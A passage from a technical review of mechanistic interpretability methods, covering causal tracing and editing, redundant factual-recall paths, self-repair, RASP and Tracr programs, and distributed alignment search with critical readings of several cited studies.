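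Hase and colleagues suggest that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a normal run, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Because every block adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what several others contributed. This fits the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. If they are, we wouldn't expect edits to fail away from the traced layer. But the conjecture also weakens the original argument from editing, because if edits succeed in almost every layer, a successful edit at layer 6 is little evidence that layer 6 held the fact.

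Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with attention heads. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B and added a vector to each, which made the model's answers more truthful. Doing the same to random heads often had no noticeable effect, so the chosen heads looked special. Wang and Veitch used fine-tuning to search for the best edit at a given set of heads. The best edit at the 16 chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning attention weights throughout the model, but the best edits at 16 random heads were often just as good. They also edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five of these edits matched the full fine-tuning.

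This experiment shows why a comparison with random locations can mislead. The original heads were chosen with probes, and the simple edit was computed from the same activations as those probes, which gave it an advantage at the heads where the probes did well. A fair comparison has to optimise the edit at every location. The experiment doesn't test causal tracing, because the original heads weren't found by patching.

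### One fact, several sets of layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Their method uses two kinds of patch, both applied only at the positions of the name.

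A "lock" copies the residual stream after one layer into all the later layers, so that they don't process the name any further. The necessary processing ends at the lowest layer where the model can be locked and still give the right answer. An "isolate" patch tests a proposed path of layers. It feeds the name's token vectors straight into the first layer on the path, then feeds each layer's output into the next layer on the path. The skipped layers receive activations from a prompt about somebody else.

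Hochman and colleagues illustrate the search with "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German":

1. Run "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", which gives "English", and save the activations at his name.
2. Lock the Merkel prompt after each layer in turn. Layer 9 is the lowest that still gives "German", so the path can end there.
3. Feed Merkel's token vectors straight into layer 5, with Gates's activations in the layers below. The model answers "English", so this skips too much.
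4. Feed them into layer 4 instead. The model answers "German", and no higher layer works, so layer 4 is the first on the path.
5. Feed the output of layer 4 into the highest layer that still gives "German", which is layer 8. Layers 5 to 7 receive Gates's activations.
6. Stop if locking the model after layer 8 gives "German". Otherwise, continue the search up to layer 9.

This search is greedy because it makes the longest possible jump each time. Hochman and colleagues looked for an alternative path by running the search again and letting the path end anywhere in the model. They did this for 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly.

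| | LLaMA, main path | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average length, counting the token vectors as a step | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Average skip, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of prompts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of prompts in each model, joining the start of the main path to the end of the alternative also produced a working path. A greedy search misses many combinations, so there are probably more working paths than it found.

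These results are good evidence that recalling a fact usually takes several layers. The evidence that those layers are scattered is weaker for LLaMA, where only 33.1% of main paths skip any layers, compared with 78.6% in Qwen. The typical LLaMA path is an unbroken run of early layers. The search favours long jumps, which may partly explain why the alternative paths end so late.

The state at the end of a path is not always enough by itself to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues gave the later layers this state but used the other person's activations in all the earlier layers, LLaMA stopped giving the right answer in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. In about half of LLaMA's main paths, at least one layer along the way also had to pass information about the name directly to later words.

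The layers on a path are necessary when the rest of the path is fixed and every skipped layer contains information about Bill Gates, but they may not be necessary in a normal run. If we corrupted one of them in a normal run, the model might still answer "German" by using an alternative path. Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether models use the alternative paths in normal runs.

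They suggest that edits can work at layers other than the traced one because recalling a fact takes several steps, and an edit can intervene at any necessary step. They did not test this explanation by editing, and it can't easily explain why edits to GPT-J worked as late as layer 25. If GPT-J resembles LLaMA, it finishes the necessary processing of the name long before that layer. The result fits better with the idea that a late edit overrides earlier contributions.

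### Self-repair

Alternative routes also affect what happens when researchers remove a component. In the indirect object circuit, removing the name movers causes backup heads to take over. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed a whole attention layer during factual recall, another compensated. They also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the most likely word. Most removals affected only a few later layers, and compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

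Researchers measure such self-repair by comparing the change in the output with the contribution they removed. If a head directly adds 2.0 to the score of "are", but removing it lowers the score by only 0.6, other components must have made up the remaining 1.4.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for every attention head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of the model's training data. It replaced each head's output with one from another text and averaged the results over the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but the repair was imperfect. A small effect therefore doesn't rule out a large direct contribution, but we can't assume there is one either.

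Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that components that seem to switch on to repair damage were usually active all along. Suppose one component adds 4.0 to the logit difference, and a later component responds by subtracting 1.5. Removing the first component's signal also stops the subtraction, so the logit difference falls by only 2.5. The later component has only stopped opposing the first, even though the smaller drop looks like repair. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

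They tested this idea by removing signals gradually. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each whether short statements were true, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed in a single detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their values on one statement towards their values on its partner, and measured the contribution of later components at each step.

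If a later component switches on only after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. If it is a counterweight, its contribution should change steadily from the start. Ahmad and colleagues model the steady change as

contribution = a + γλ

where λ is the strength of the original signal. It is +1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is gone, and −1 when the neuron has its partner's value. A negative γ indicates a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two others, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

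This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases, but weaker evidence that the relationship is exactly linear. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that five points could fit other smooth curves. They also chose the 81 components because the components' weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere. Three of the ten heads in GPT-2 Small did not clearly follow the pattern, and other mechanisms may explain their behaviour.

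### Activations the model never produces

The same scale shows how far an ablation departs from the model's normal activations. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, then setting it to v gives a signal strength of

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), with m = (a + a′)/2.

Suppose the neuron has the value 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Setting it to 3 removes the signal that distinguishes them (λ = 0). Setting it to zero gives λ = 2(3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3, which reverses the signal and makes it three times as strong instead of removing it. If the average over the dataset is 3.5, setting the neuron to the average gives λ = +0.5 and leaves half of the signal in place. Two researchers who both say they "ablated" the neuron could therefore get very different results.

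Ahmad and colleagues claim that their linear rule holds only between −1 and +1, where the neuron's values lie between those it takes on the two statements. Below −1, the later components' responses level off. Researchers who have paired inputs can stay within this range and report where their replacement value falls within it. This reduces the problem without eliminating it, because the model still combines one neuron's value from the false statement with the other neurons' values from the true one.

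The isolate patch has a similar problem. In the Merkel example, layer 8 receives the output of layer 4 instead of layer 7. A failure could mean that layers 5 to 7 recall something about Merkel, or just that they put the vector into a form that layer 8 can use. Hochman and colleagues reasonably count both as necessary processing, but only the first would mean that those layers store part of the fact.

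They also checked whether using the other person's activations affected the results, by filling the skipped layers with a saved copy of Merkel's own activations instead. The main paths hardly changed, and in LLaMA their average length went from 5.91 to 5.88. The alternative paths had similar lengths but ended later, at layer 17.73 on average instead of 13.93, so their location depends partly on the method. Repeating an experiment with a different replacement is an easy way to find such problems.

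### Does location help with repair?

If researchers know which layers produce an error, they might be able to correct it there. Several kinds of intervention change behaviour in useful ways. ROME can replace one answer with another, and amplifying a few syntactic heads improved accuracy on some grammatical tests. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects over 200 papers on applied interpretability, including some that suppress particular components to stop a model mixing up languages. *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) describes edits to individual neurons that remove sensitive information.

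Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, report much less success. They gave two models 400 descriptions of medical situations, 144 of which required urgent action, and tried to correct the cases the models missed. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 urgent cases. Yet a probe on its activations separated urgent from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen urgent case scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98% of the time.

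| Intervention on Qwen | Missed cases corrected (of 79) | Correct detections lost (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| Clamping 20 SAE features at layer 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding a correction vector at layer 22, standard strength | 6 | 6 |
| The same, five times as strong | 16 | 5 |
| Adding a similar vector at layer 23, standard strength | 5 | 5 |
| The same, ten times as strong | 19 | 4 |

The other model, Steerling-8B, passes its computation through a layer of named medical concepts. Changing the relevant concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed cases but lost 25 of 47 correct detections. Changing random concepts gave similar results, so there is no sign that the choice of concepts mattered. In Qwen, at five times the standard strength, the layer 23 vector produced a net gain of 10 cases, compared with a net loss of 6 for a random vector. Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods can't reliably turn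 a model's internal information into correct answers.

The gap between the probe and the model's answers is probably smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues classified the answers by searching for keywords, and a better search raised the measured share of urgent cases that Qwen detected from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have had an easier task. Doctors wrote half of the descriptions, and two thirds of those were urgent, compared with only 6% of the real patient messages that made up the other half. A classifier that only recognised where a description came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Evaluating the probe within each half separately would be more informative.

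The table also leaves out harmless cases. Steering that made Qwen call everything urgent would correct every missed case and lose no correct detections, so we need to know how many false alarms each method adds. The result for SAE features is odd because even clamping random features changed no outputs. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated, but the result would have been the same if the intervention had not been applied properly. They could tell which happened by measuring how much the activations changed just after layer 14 and in later layers.

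Most importantly, this study doesn't test whether finding the layers that cause errors helps repair them, because Basu and colleagues did not first use patching to find those layers. They chose layer 14 because it is in the middle, layer 22 because scores for words like "emergency" differed most there between detected and missed cases, and layer 23 because the probe did best there. Their "activation patching" adds an average difference vector to the stream. The study does show a narrower but useful result, that information a probe can read is a poor guide to fixing errors in this task.

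*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) cites the study as evidence that tools applied after training can explain a model but can't change it systematically. One medical task is too little evidence for that general claim. The best evidence on causal location is still the comparison by Hase and colleagues, who found that always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing located for each fact. Somebody who wants to fix an error should therefore treat the located component as one candidate among several. They should optimise the same edit at the located component, at random ones and at a sensible default, then compare both corrections and side effects.

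### What to check before trusting a location

Suppose patching identifies one head, A, as the source of the preference for "are" after "The keys next to the counter". Researchers should patch A in both directions, because corrupting A alone may have no effect if a second head, B, carries the same information.

Removing A and B together tests whether they back each other up. Suppose that removing A lowers the preference for "are" by 0.3, removing B lowers it by 0.2, and removing both lowers it by 2.4. If they acted independently, we would expect a fall of about 0.5. The extra 1.9 shows that each can largely replace the other, which we could not learn from removing either one alone. Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, so it makes sense to start with components whose contributions change when researchers remove A. Some of these may normally counteract A rather than back it up. To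 tell the two kinds apart, researchers can reduce A's signal in several steps and see whether the other component's contribution changes steadily or only after a certain point.

Researchers should also search for other routes after finding one. They can hold A and the rest of the proposed circuit at their values from the "key" sentence, then look for other components that can restore "are". If they find some, they can still claim that A contributes to the choice of verb, but not that it is the only place where the model handles number. The search should use at least two kinds of replacement, since the kind used can change which routes appear.

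Finally, the claimed role should predict behaviour on sentences that weren't used to find the head. If A carries the number of the subject, giving it a singular value should have little effect on the choice between "stood" and "fell", which don't change with number. The claim should also predict some of the model's mistakes. If A attends to "counters" instead of "key" in certain sentences, the model should choose the wrong verb more often there, unless another component supplies the right number. Before looking at the model's answers, researchers can write down which sentences they expect it to get wrong.

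## Writing a rule system and testing it against the layers

"Agree with the subject" is too vague to test inside a network. It doesn't say what the network has to represent, or what should happen to the verb if somebody changes that representation. Researchers make it testable by writing it as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a stated function computes each variable from others. In "The keys next to the counter", let S be the subject noun and D the distracting noun. The rule needs one inner variable, N, and an output, V:

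N = the number of S

V = "are" if N is plural, "is" if N is singular

To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a constant and leave the other equations alone. If we set N to singular, V becomes "is" even though S is still "keys". Leaving D out of both equations also implies that changing "counter" to "counters" has no effect on the verb.

The hypothesis also needs a competing rule to compare it with. Replacing S with D in the first equation gives the rule "agree with the nearest noun", which picks the same verb as the subject rule whenever the two nouns have the same number. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) uses sentences in which the numbers differ, such as "The farmer near the clerks knows many people". After "clerks", the subject rule gives "knows" and the nearest-noun rule gives "know".

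When N is the only inner variable, it alone determines the verb, so taking N from a source sentence always makes the rule predict the source's verb. The hypothesis that the layer carries a finished answer makes the same prediction, so the test can't distinguish the two. Adding a second variable fixes this. Let T be the tense, and let V be "is", "are", "was" or "were" depending on N and T. The correct verb is "were" for the base "Yesterday the keys next to the counter" and "is" for the source "Today the key next to the counter". If we take only N from the source, the rule predicts "was", which is correct for neither sentence. Copying a finished answer can't produce "was", so the test can now distinguish the two hypotheses.

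### Rules written as transformer programs

The equations don't show how a transformer could find the subject. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), a programming language for writing out the steps a transformer could take. RASP works on sequences with one entry per token. Elementwise operations compute each entry from entries at the same position in other sequences, as an MLP block does. Only two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head.

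Select compares every pair of positions and returns a table of true and false values, which corresponds to the attention pattern. Aggregate then averages the values at the positions that each row selects. For example, select(indices, indices, <) makes each position select all the earlier ones. If the values are 1, 2 and 3, the first position selects nothing and gets 0, the second gets 1, and the third gets 1.5, the average of 1 and 2.

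The agreement rule could look like this in RASP:

```
is_noun = tokens in NOUNS
earlier = select(indices, indices, <)
first   = is_noun and (aggregate(earlier, indicator(is_noun)) == 0)
plural  = aggregate(select(first, True, ==), indicator(tokens in PLURALS))
verb    = "are" if plural == 1 else "is"
```

The third line marks the first noun, which is "keys" in "The keys next to the counter". The fourth line copies this noun's number to every position, including "counter", where the model has to predict the verb.

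We have to be more specific in the program than in the equations. One attention step checks for earlier nouns, and another copies the number. The copying step depends on the result of the check, so the program needs two layers. The program also makes it obvious that our rule is "agree with the first noun", which gives the wrong verb after "Next to the cabinets the key". To find the true subject, a program would have to recognise that "cabinets" belongs to a prepositional phrase.

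A RASP program shows that a certain number of heads and layers is enough for a task, but a trained model may do the task another way. Weiss and colleagues trained a small transformer to count, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. They trained it to reproduce their program's attention patterns as well as the answers, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with similar patterns. This shows that a transformer can learn the program's solution, but not that it would do so if trained on the answers alone. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the match between trained attention and RASP programs varies by task and is only partial for reversing a sequence.

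RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. It also covers only tasks that a person knows how to program. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP.

Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, restrict RASP to true and false values. In this version, B-RASP, an attention operation doesn't average. It picks the leftmost or rightmost position that meets a condition and returns a value from there, or a default if no position qualifies. The number variable then takes one line:

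N(i) := ◀ⱼ [1, Noun(j)] Plural(j) : 0

Here i is the position that receives the value, and j ranges over the positions it could come from. The 1 means every position is available, Noun(j) is the condition, and ◀ picks the leftmost match. The operation returns 1 if that noun is plural and 0 otherwise, including when there is no noun. Replacing ◀ with ▶ gives the nearest-noun rule, which picks the rightmost noun.

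The B-RASP version needs one attention step where the RASP program needed two, because B-RASP has a built-in operation for picking the leftmost match. The number of layers we predict therefore depends partly on the language we write the hypothesis in. B-RASP can also express more complicated rules. For example, a program can check brackets nested up to two deep by marking each bracket that matches its neighbour, then checking that each remaining bracket matches the nearest unmarked one.

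Yang and colleagues proved that B-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that have no position embeddings and whose heads each attend to a single position on one side of the current one. Both are also equivalent to formulas of linear temporal logic, a standard language for statements about order. Such a transformer can check that a string repeats "ab", but not that it consists of an even number of a's. Real transformers spread their attention over several positions, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. It also covers only what a transformer can compute, not what it will learn in training.

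The compiler described by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer:

1. Draw a graph of the program's operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Turn each elementwise operation into an MLP block and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head.
4. Assign these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
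5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. Since we know where each variable is, we can check whether an interpretability method finds it. The test of ACDC on compiled transformers, described earlier, was a check of this kind.

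Compiled models are much tidier than trained ones, which often store many features in overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues suggest compressing the residual stream with a learned projection to make the models more realistic. Failure on a compiled model casts serious doubt on a method, but success there is only weak evidence that the method will work on Pythia or GPT-2.

### Matching interventions

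Researchers test whether a network follows such a program using causal abstraction, the relation in which a simpler causal model and a network respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. It requires an alignment, which specifies the part of the network that stands for each variable and the activations that count as each value.

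They show that any alignment combines three simplifications. For the agreement rule, we ignore everything in the network that has no counterpart in the rule, treat a group of numbers in the network as the single variable N, and count a range of activations as "plural". The rule is an abstraction of the network if changing the network and then simplifying always gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the matching change to the rule. The theory also covers activation patching, path patching and causal tracing as special cases.

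Researchers test this with interchange interventions. They give a variable the value it has under the source input, both in the rule system and in the network, and compare the outputs. In the network this is just activation patching, but the rule now predicts in advance what each patch should do. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of correct predictions:

IIA(V) = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ network(b, with A from s) = rule(b, with V from s) ]

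The sum runs over the pairs of base b and source s in a test set D. A is the part of the network aligned with the variable V, and the bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

The chance level for IIA depends on the test pairs and on the baseline used. Suppose the rule predicts that a swap leaves the answer unchanged for 60% of the pairs. A patch that does nothing then scores 0.60 on a network that already answers correctly. If researchers keep only pairs where the answer should change, the same patch scores 0. Guessing between two equally likely answers scores 0.50 in either case. A study should therefore report the IIA on its own test pairs for a patch that does nothing, a random direction and an untrained network.

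### Distributed alignment search

The remaining problem is to find A. A variable may be spread over many neurons, each of which also does other things, so swapping neurons can fail even when the network follows the rule. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1:

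h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which the network reads as "true" if it is positive

The network answers all four inputs correctly. We use p = 0, q = 1 as the base and p = 1, q = 1 as the source. If we replace only the base's value of p with the source's, the rule predicts "true". To test whether h₁ stands for p, we copy h₁ from the source, where it is 0.60. The output is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, or "false", so the test fails.

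However, the network does represent p, as a direction across both neurons. Raising p by 1 moves the activation by (0.94, 0.34). If we swap the activation along that direction instead, (−0.34, 0.94) becomes (0.60, 1.28). The output is now 0.08, which is "true", as the rule predicts.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. Let h_b and h_s be the activations on the base and source inputs. The swap gives

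h̃ = h_b + R(Rᵀh_s − Rᵀh_b)

The columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace supposed to hold the variable. Rᵀh_s and Rᵀh_b are the coordinates of the two activations within that subspace. The bracket is the change from the base's coordinates to the source's, and multiplying by R converts that change back into the full activation space. Everything outside the subspace keeps its value from the base run.

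To find R, researchers run many swaps and adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the network's output and the rule's prediction, while keeping the network's weights fixed. They then measure IIA, ideally on new pairs. They still have to choose the layer, the position and the number of directions.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to take four objects and say whether the first two and the last two are either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. They tested several rules, all of which solve the task perfectly. A rule that computes both equalities and then compares them reached an IIA of 1.00. A rule whose only inner variable is the identity of the first object never scored above 0.55. Swapping groups of neurons without a learned rotation gave at most 0.73 for the rule with both equalities. These scores come from the pairs used to train the rotation, so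 they may be somewhat too high.

A second experiment shows that a perfect score doesn't prove the model represents the rule's variable. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a transformer that reads whole sentences, to predict whether one sentence implies another that differs in a single word. The rule had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car", and it reached an IIA of 1.00. They then split the subspace they had found for this variable into two parts, one for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 0.98. So the subspace held the identities of the two words, and later layers could compute the relation between them.

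The same could happen with agreement, where intervening on a subspace changes "are" to "is" but the subspace might hold the noun itself instead of its number. Researchers can check this by learning a second rotation inside the subspace for the noun's identity.

### Testing a known program

Lu, Schmidt and Zhao (2026), in *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, applied these methods to adding 1 to a binary number. The rule system comes from a B-RASP program. Number the bits from left to right, so that bit 1 is the largest and bit n the smallest. For each position k:

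copied bit: B(k) = the k-th bit of the input

carry: C(k) = 1 if every bit to the right of k is 1, and 0 otherwise

output: Y(k) = B(k) XOR C(k), which is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1

The input 1011 gives 1100. For the second bit, the input bit B is 0 and the carry C is 1, so Y is 1. If we replace this carry with the one from the source input 1010, which is 0 because the last bit of 1010 is 0, the rule predicts 0 XOR 0 = 0. The network's second output bit should therefore change from 1 to 0.

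That swap agrees with the rule but doesn't test it very hard. The source's own second output bit is also 0, and so is the prediction if we replace XOR with AND or OR. Using 1110 as the base and 1011 as the source makes a better test:

| Base | Source | Base's own second bit | Source's own second bit | XOR predicts | AND predicts | OR predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 1010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
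| 1110 | 1011 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, a network can give 0 only if it combines the base's bit with the source's carry as XOR does.

Lu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers, two heads per layer and about 400,000 parameters on numbers of 8 to 24 bits. They used half of the available inputs for training, and the models got every test number right. Recurrent networks of the same size memorised the training inputs but failed on new ones. Lu and colleagues then ran DAS with a single direction per variable, keeping only pairs in which that variable differed. These are the scores for 16 bits:

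| Residual stream after | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 attention | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 MLP | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
| Layer 2 attention | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Layer 2 MLP | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

They treat a score of 0.5 as chance. Each variable scores highest where they expected it, with the bit copied by attention, the carry in the first MLP block and the output in the second. The prediction for the carry is less secure than it looks because an MLP block has access only to its own position, so attention must first gather information about the bits to the right. Under the B-RASP rules, the carry would also be an attention operation.

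Linear probes could read all three variables with at least 97% accuracy, but when Lu and colleagues swapped activations along the probes' directions, IIA was only 0.68 to 0.82. Swapping single neurons gave an IIA of 0.59 to 0.73. Sparse autoencoders, trained without any knowledge of the rule, found features pointing in nearly the same directions as DAS, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.91.

The three best scores are not equally strong evidence. The network computes its answer from the residual stream after the last MLP block, using a fixed set of weights for each symbol. Apart from some rescaling, the choice between 0 and 1 depends on a single direction in the stream at that point. Swapping in the source's value along that direction makes the network give the source's answer, however the network arrived at it. Any accurate network should therefore score close to 1 for the output bit,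 so the 0.97 is little evidence that this one uses XOR. The scores for the copied bit and the carry matter more, because later blocks still have to combine those two values.

For the same reason, the carry's score of 0.92 after the last MLP block is puzzling. No block remains that could combine a new carry with the base's bit. Lu and colleagues say that the carry persists in the residual stream. That may be true, but its presence there can't produce the right output.

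Lu and colleagues also ran controls. On an untrained transformer, all three scores were 0.50 or 0.51. On a transformer trained to subtract 1 instead, the copied bit still scored 0.97, as it should, since both tasks need it. The carry and output fell to 0.54 and 0.52. They then went back to the original transformer and tested wrong rules:

| Rule for the output | Copied bit | Carry | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
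| XOR | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| AND | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| OR | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The paper concludes that DAS doesn't find a good match for just any rule, and that it tests each variable separately. But these scores are hard to reconcile with the formula for IIA. The formula always compares the network's output with the rule's output, so changing the rule for the output also changes the predictions for swaps of the carry. In the swap from 1011 into 1110, a network that passes the test with XOR must fail it with AND or OR, so the carry's score should have changed.

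The OR score for the output bit is also surprising. OR and XOR differ only when the bit and the carry are both 1, which is rare because a carry reaches a bit only when every bit to its right is 1. With pairs drawn uniformly from 16-bit numbers, the two rules agree on about 94% of swaps of the output bit. A network that scores 0.97 with XOR should score above 0.9 with OR, but the paper reports 0.54. Lu and colleagues may have scored these controls differently from the way they describe. Until somebody explains the low OR score, the wrong-rule controls provide little support.

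Long carries are rare, which also limits the test of the carry itself. Only two inputs of any length carry into the top bit, 0111… and 1111…. At 24 bits, Lu and colleagues drew 50,000 numbers from nearly 17 million, so for each of the top eight bits they would expect less than one example of a carry into that bit. Unless they added such numbers on purpose, an average score of 0.95 for the carry mostly describes short carries.

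### When the rule appears during training

With 16 bits, the transformer memorised its training inputs by about step 1,800 but didn't get new ones right until about step 18,600. Researchers call this delay "grokking". Lu and colleagues repeated DAS on checkpoints saved throughout training. The lowest of the three scores rose only from 0.50 to 0.56 by step 12,500, then passed 0.95 by step 18,600, just as the model began to get new inputs right.

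The variables appeared in the order the rule uses them. The copied bit's score rose around step 14,500, the carry's around 16,000 and the output's around 17,200. The overall size of the weights, a more common measure of progress, had been falling gradually since about step 5,000. This suggests that IIA can show when a model learns a particular rule, whereas the size of the weights only shows that something is changing.

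Some of the agreement between the two curves comes from the design of the test. A swap combines a bit from one number with a carry from another, so the correct answer is often one the model never memorised. A model that can't generalise will tend to fail such tests even if it already represents the carry. The order of the three rises is more informative, though it would be more convincing if the controls were easier to interpret.

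### Price tags in Alpaca

Lu and colleagues trained a network on only one task. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, had already tried the approach on Alpaca, a general-purpose, instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say "yes" if an item costs between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

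Wu and colleagues wrote four rules that each solve the task perfectly. They used a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to use for each variable, and tested seven layers at each token from the start of the price onwards. The table gives the best score for each rule and the approximate score for a random rotation.

| What the rule computes along the way | Best IIA | Random rotation |
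|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint between the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The two limits, as a single variable | 0.72 | 0.60 |

An invented example shows how the test can distinguish these rules. The base has limits of 2 and 6 dollars and a price of 1 dollar, which is too low. The source has limits of 3 and 8 dollars and a price of 9 dollars, which is too high. The right answer is "no" in both cases. If we replace the base's value for "above the lower limit" with the source's, the base price counts as above the lower limit and is still below the upper one, so the prediction is "yes". If we instead take the limits from the source, 1 dollar is still too low, so the prediction is "no".

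The two rules that check the price against a limit beat random rotations by 0.36 to 0.40, and the other two by only 0.10 to 0.12. This is good evidence for limit checks over the midpoint. It doesn't distinguish between checking one limit and checking both, because the one-limit rule is compatible with the two-limit rule and leaves the other check to the final step. The one-limit rule's slightly higher score may only mean that one variable is easier to align than two.

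The alignments also transferred to new prompts. Wu and colleagues trained one on the limits 5.49 and 8.49, then tested it with 2.51 and 5.51. IIA was 0.94 with the original limits and 0.95 with the new ones, about the same as the model's accuracy. When they added irrelevant text before the instruction, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", the best score was still 0.83. These results show that the subspace was not limited to particular numbers or words.

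On an untrained model of the same size, the method scored 0.69 at best, close to the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, and fell to 0 on the new prompts. A very large network can contain directions that happen to push the output the right way, so testing on new prompts is as important as the original score.

The rules describe perfect answers, so even the right rule will usually score below 1 on a model that makes mistakes, as Alpaca does. On prompts that Alpaca got wrong, the two-limit rule still reached 0.71, and its scores across layers and positions correlated at 0.84 with the original scores. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the answer. They also note that a low score doesn't prove that a rule is absent, since the network may represent the rule's variables in a way that no rotation can isolate.

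### When nobody knows the rule in advance

In both studies, the researchers could write down complete solutions before looking at the network. Adding 1 has a standard procedure, and there are only a few sensible ways to check a price against two limits. Researchers can rarely list the possible solutions this way for ordinary language. Linguists can say that the verb agrees with the subject, but that describes the right answers rather than how a network finds the subject.

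One option is to look for candidate variables first. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studies how models compare quantities that combine a number and a unit. It identifies likely cues through a separate analysis of the models' behaviour, then uses DAS to test whether those cues affect the answers. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies DAS and IIA to pronoun choice. Other studies use DAS without a full rule system. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) measures how much more likely the source's continuation becomes after a swap. This locates a feature but doesn't test a sequence of steps.

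A model may also follow several rules at once. Suppose a plural subject adds 3 to the logit difference in favour of "are" and a singular subject subtracts 3, while a plural nearest noun adds 1 and a singular one subtracts 1. The subject always determines which verb has the higher logit, so the subject rule could score an IIA of 1.00 even though it wrongly leaves out the nearest noun's effect. IIA doesn't measure that effect because it only records which verb has the higher logit. Researchers can detect it by also swapping the number of the nearest noun and measuring the change in the logit difference.

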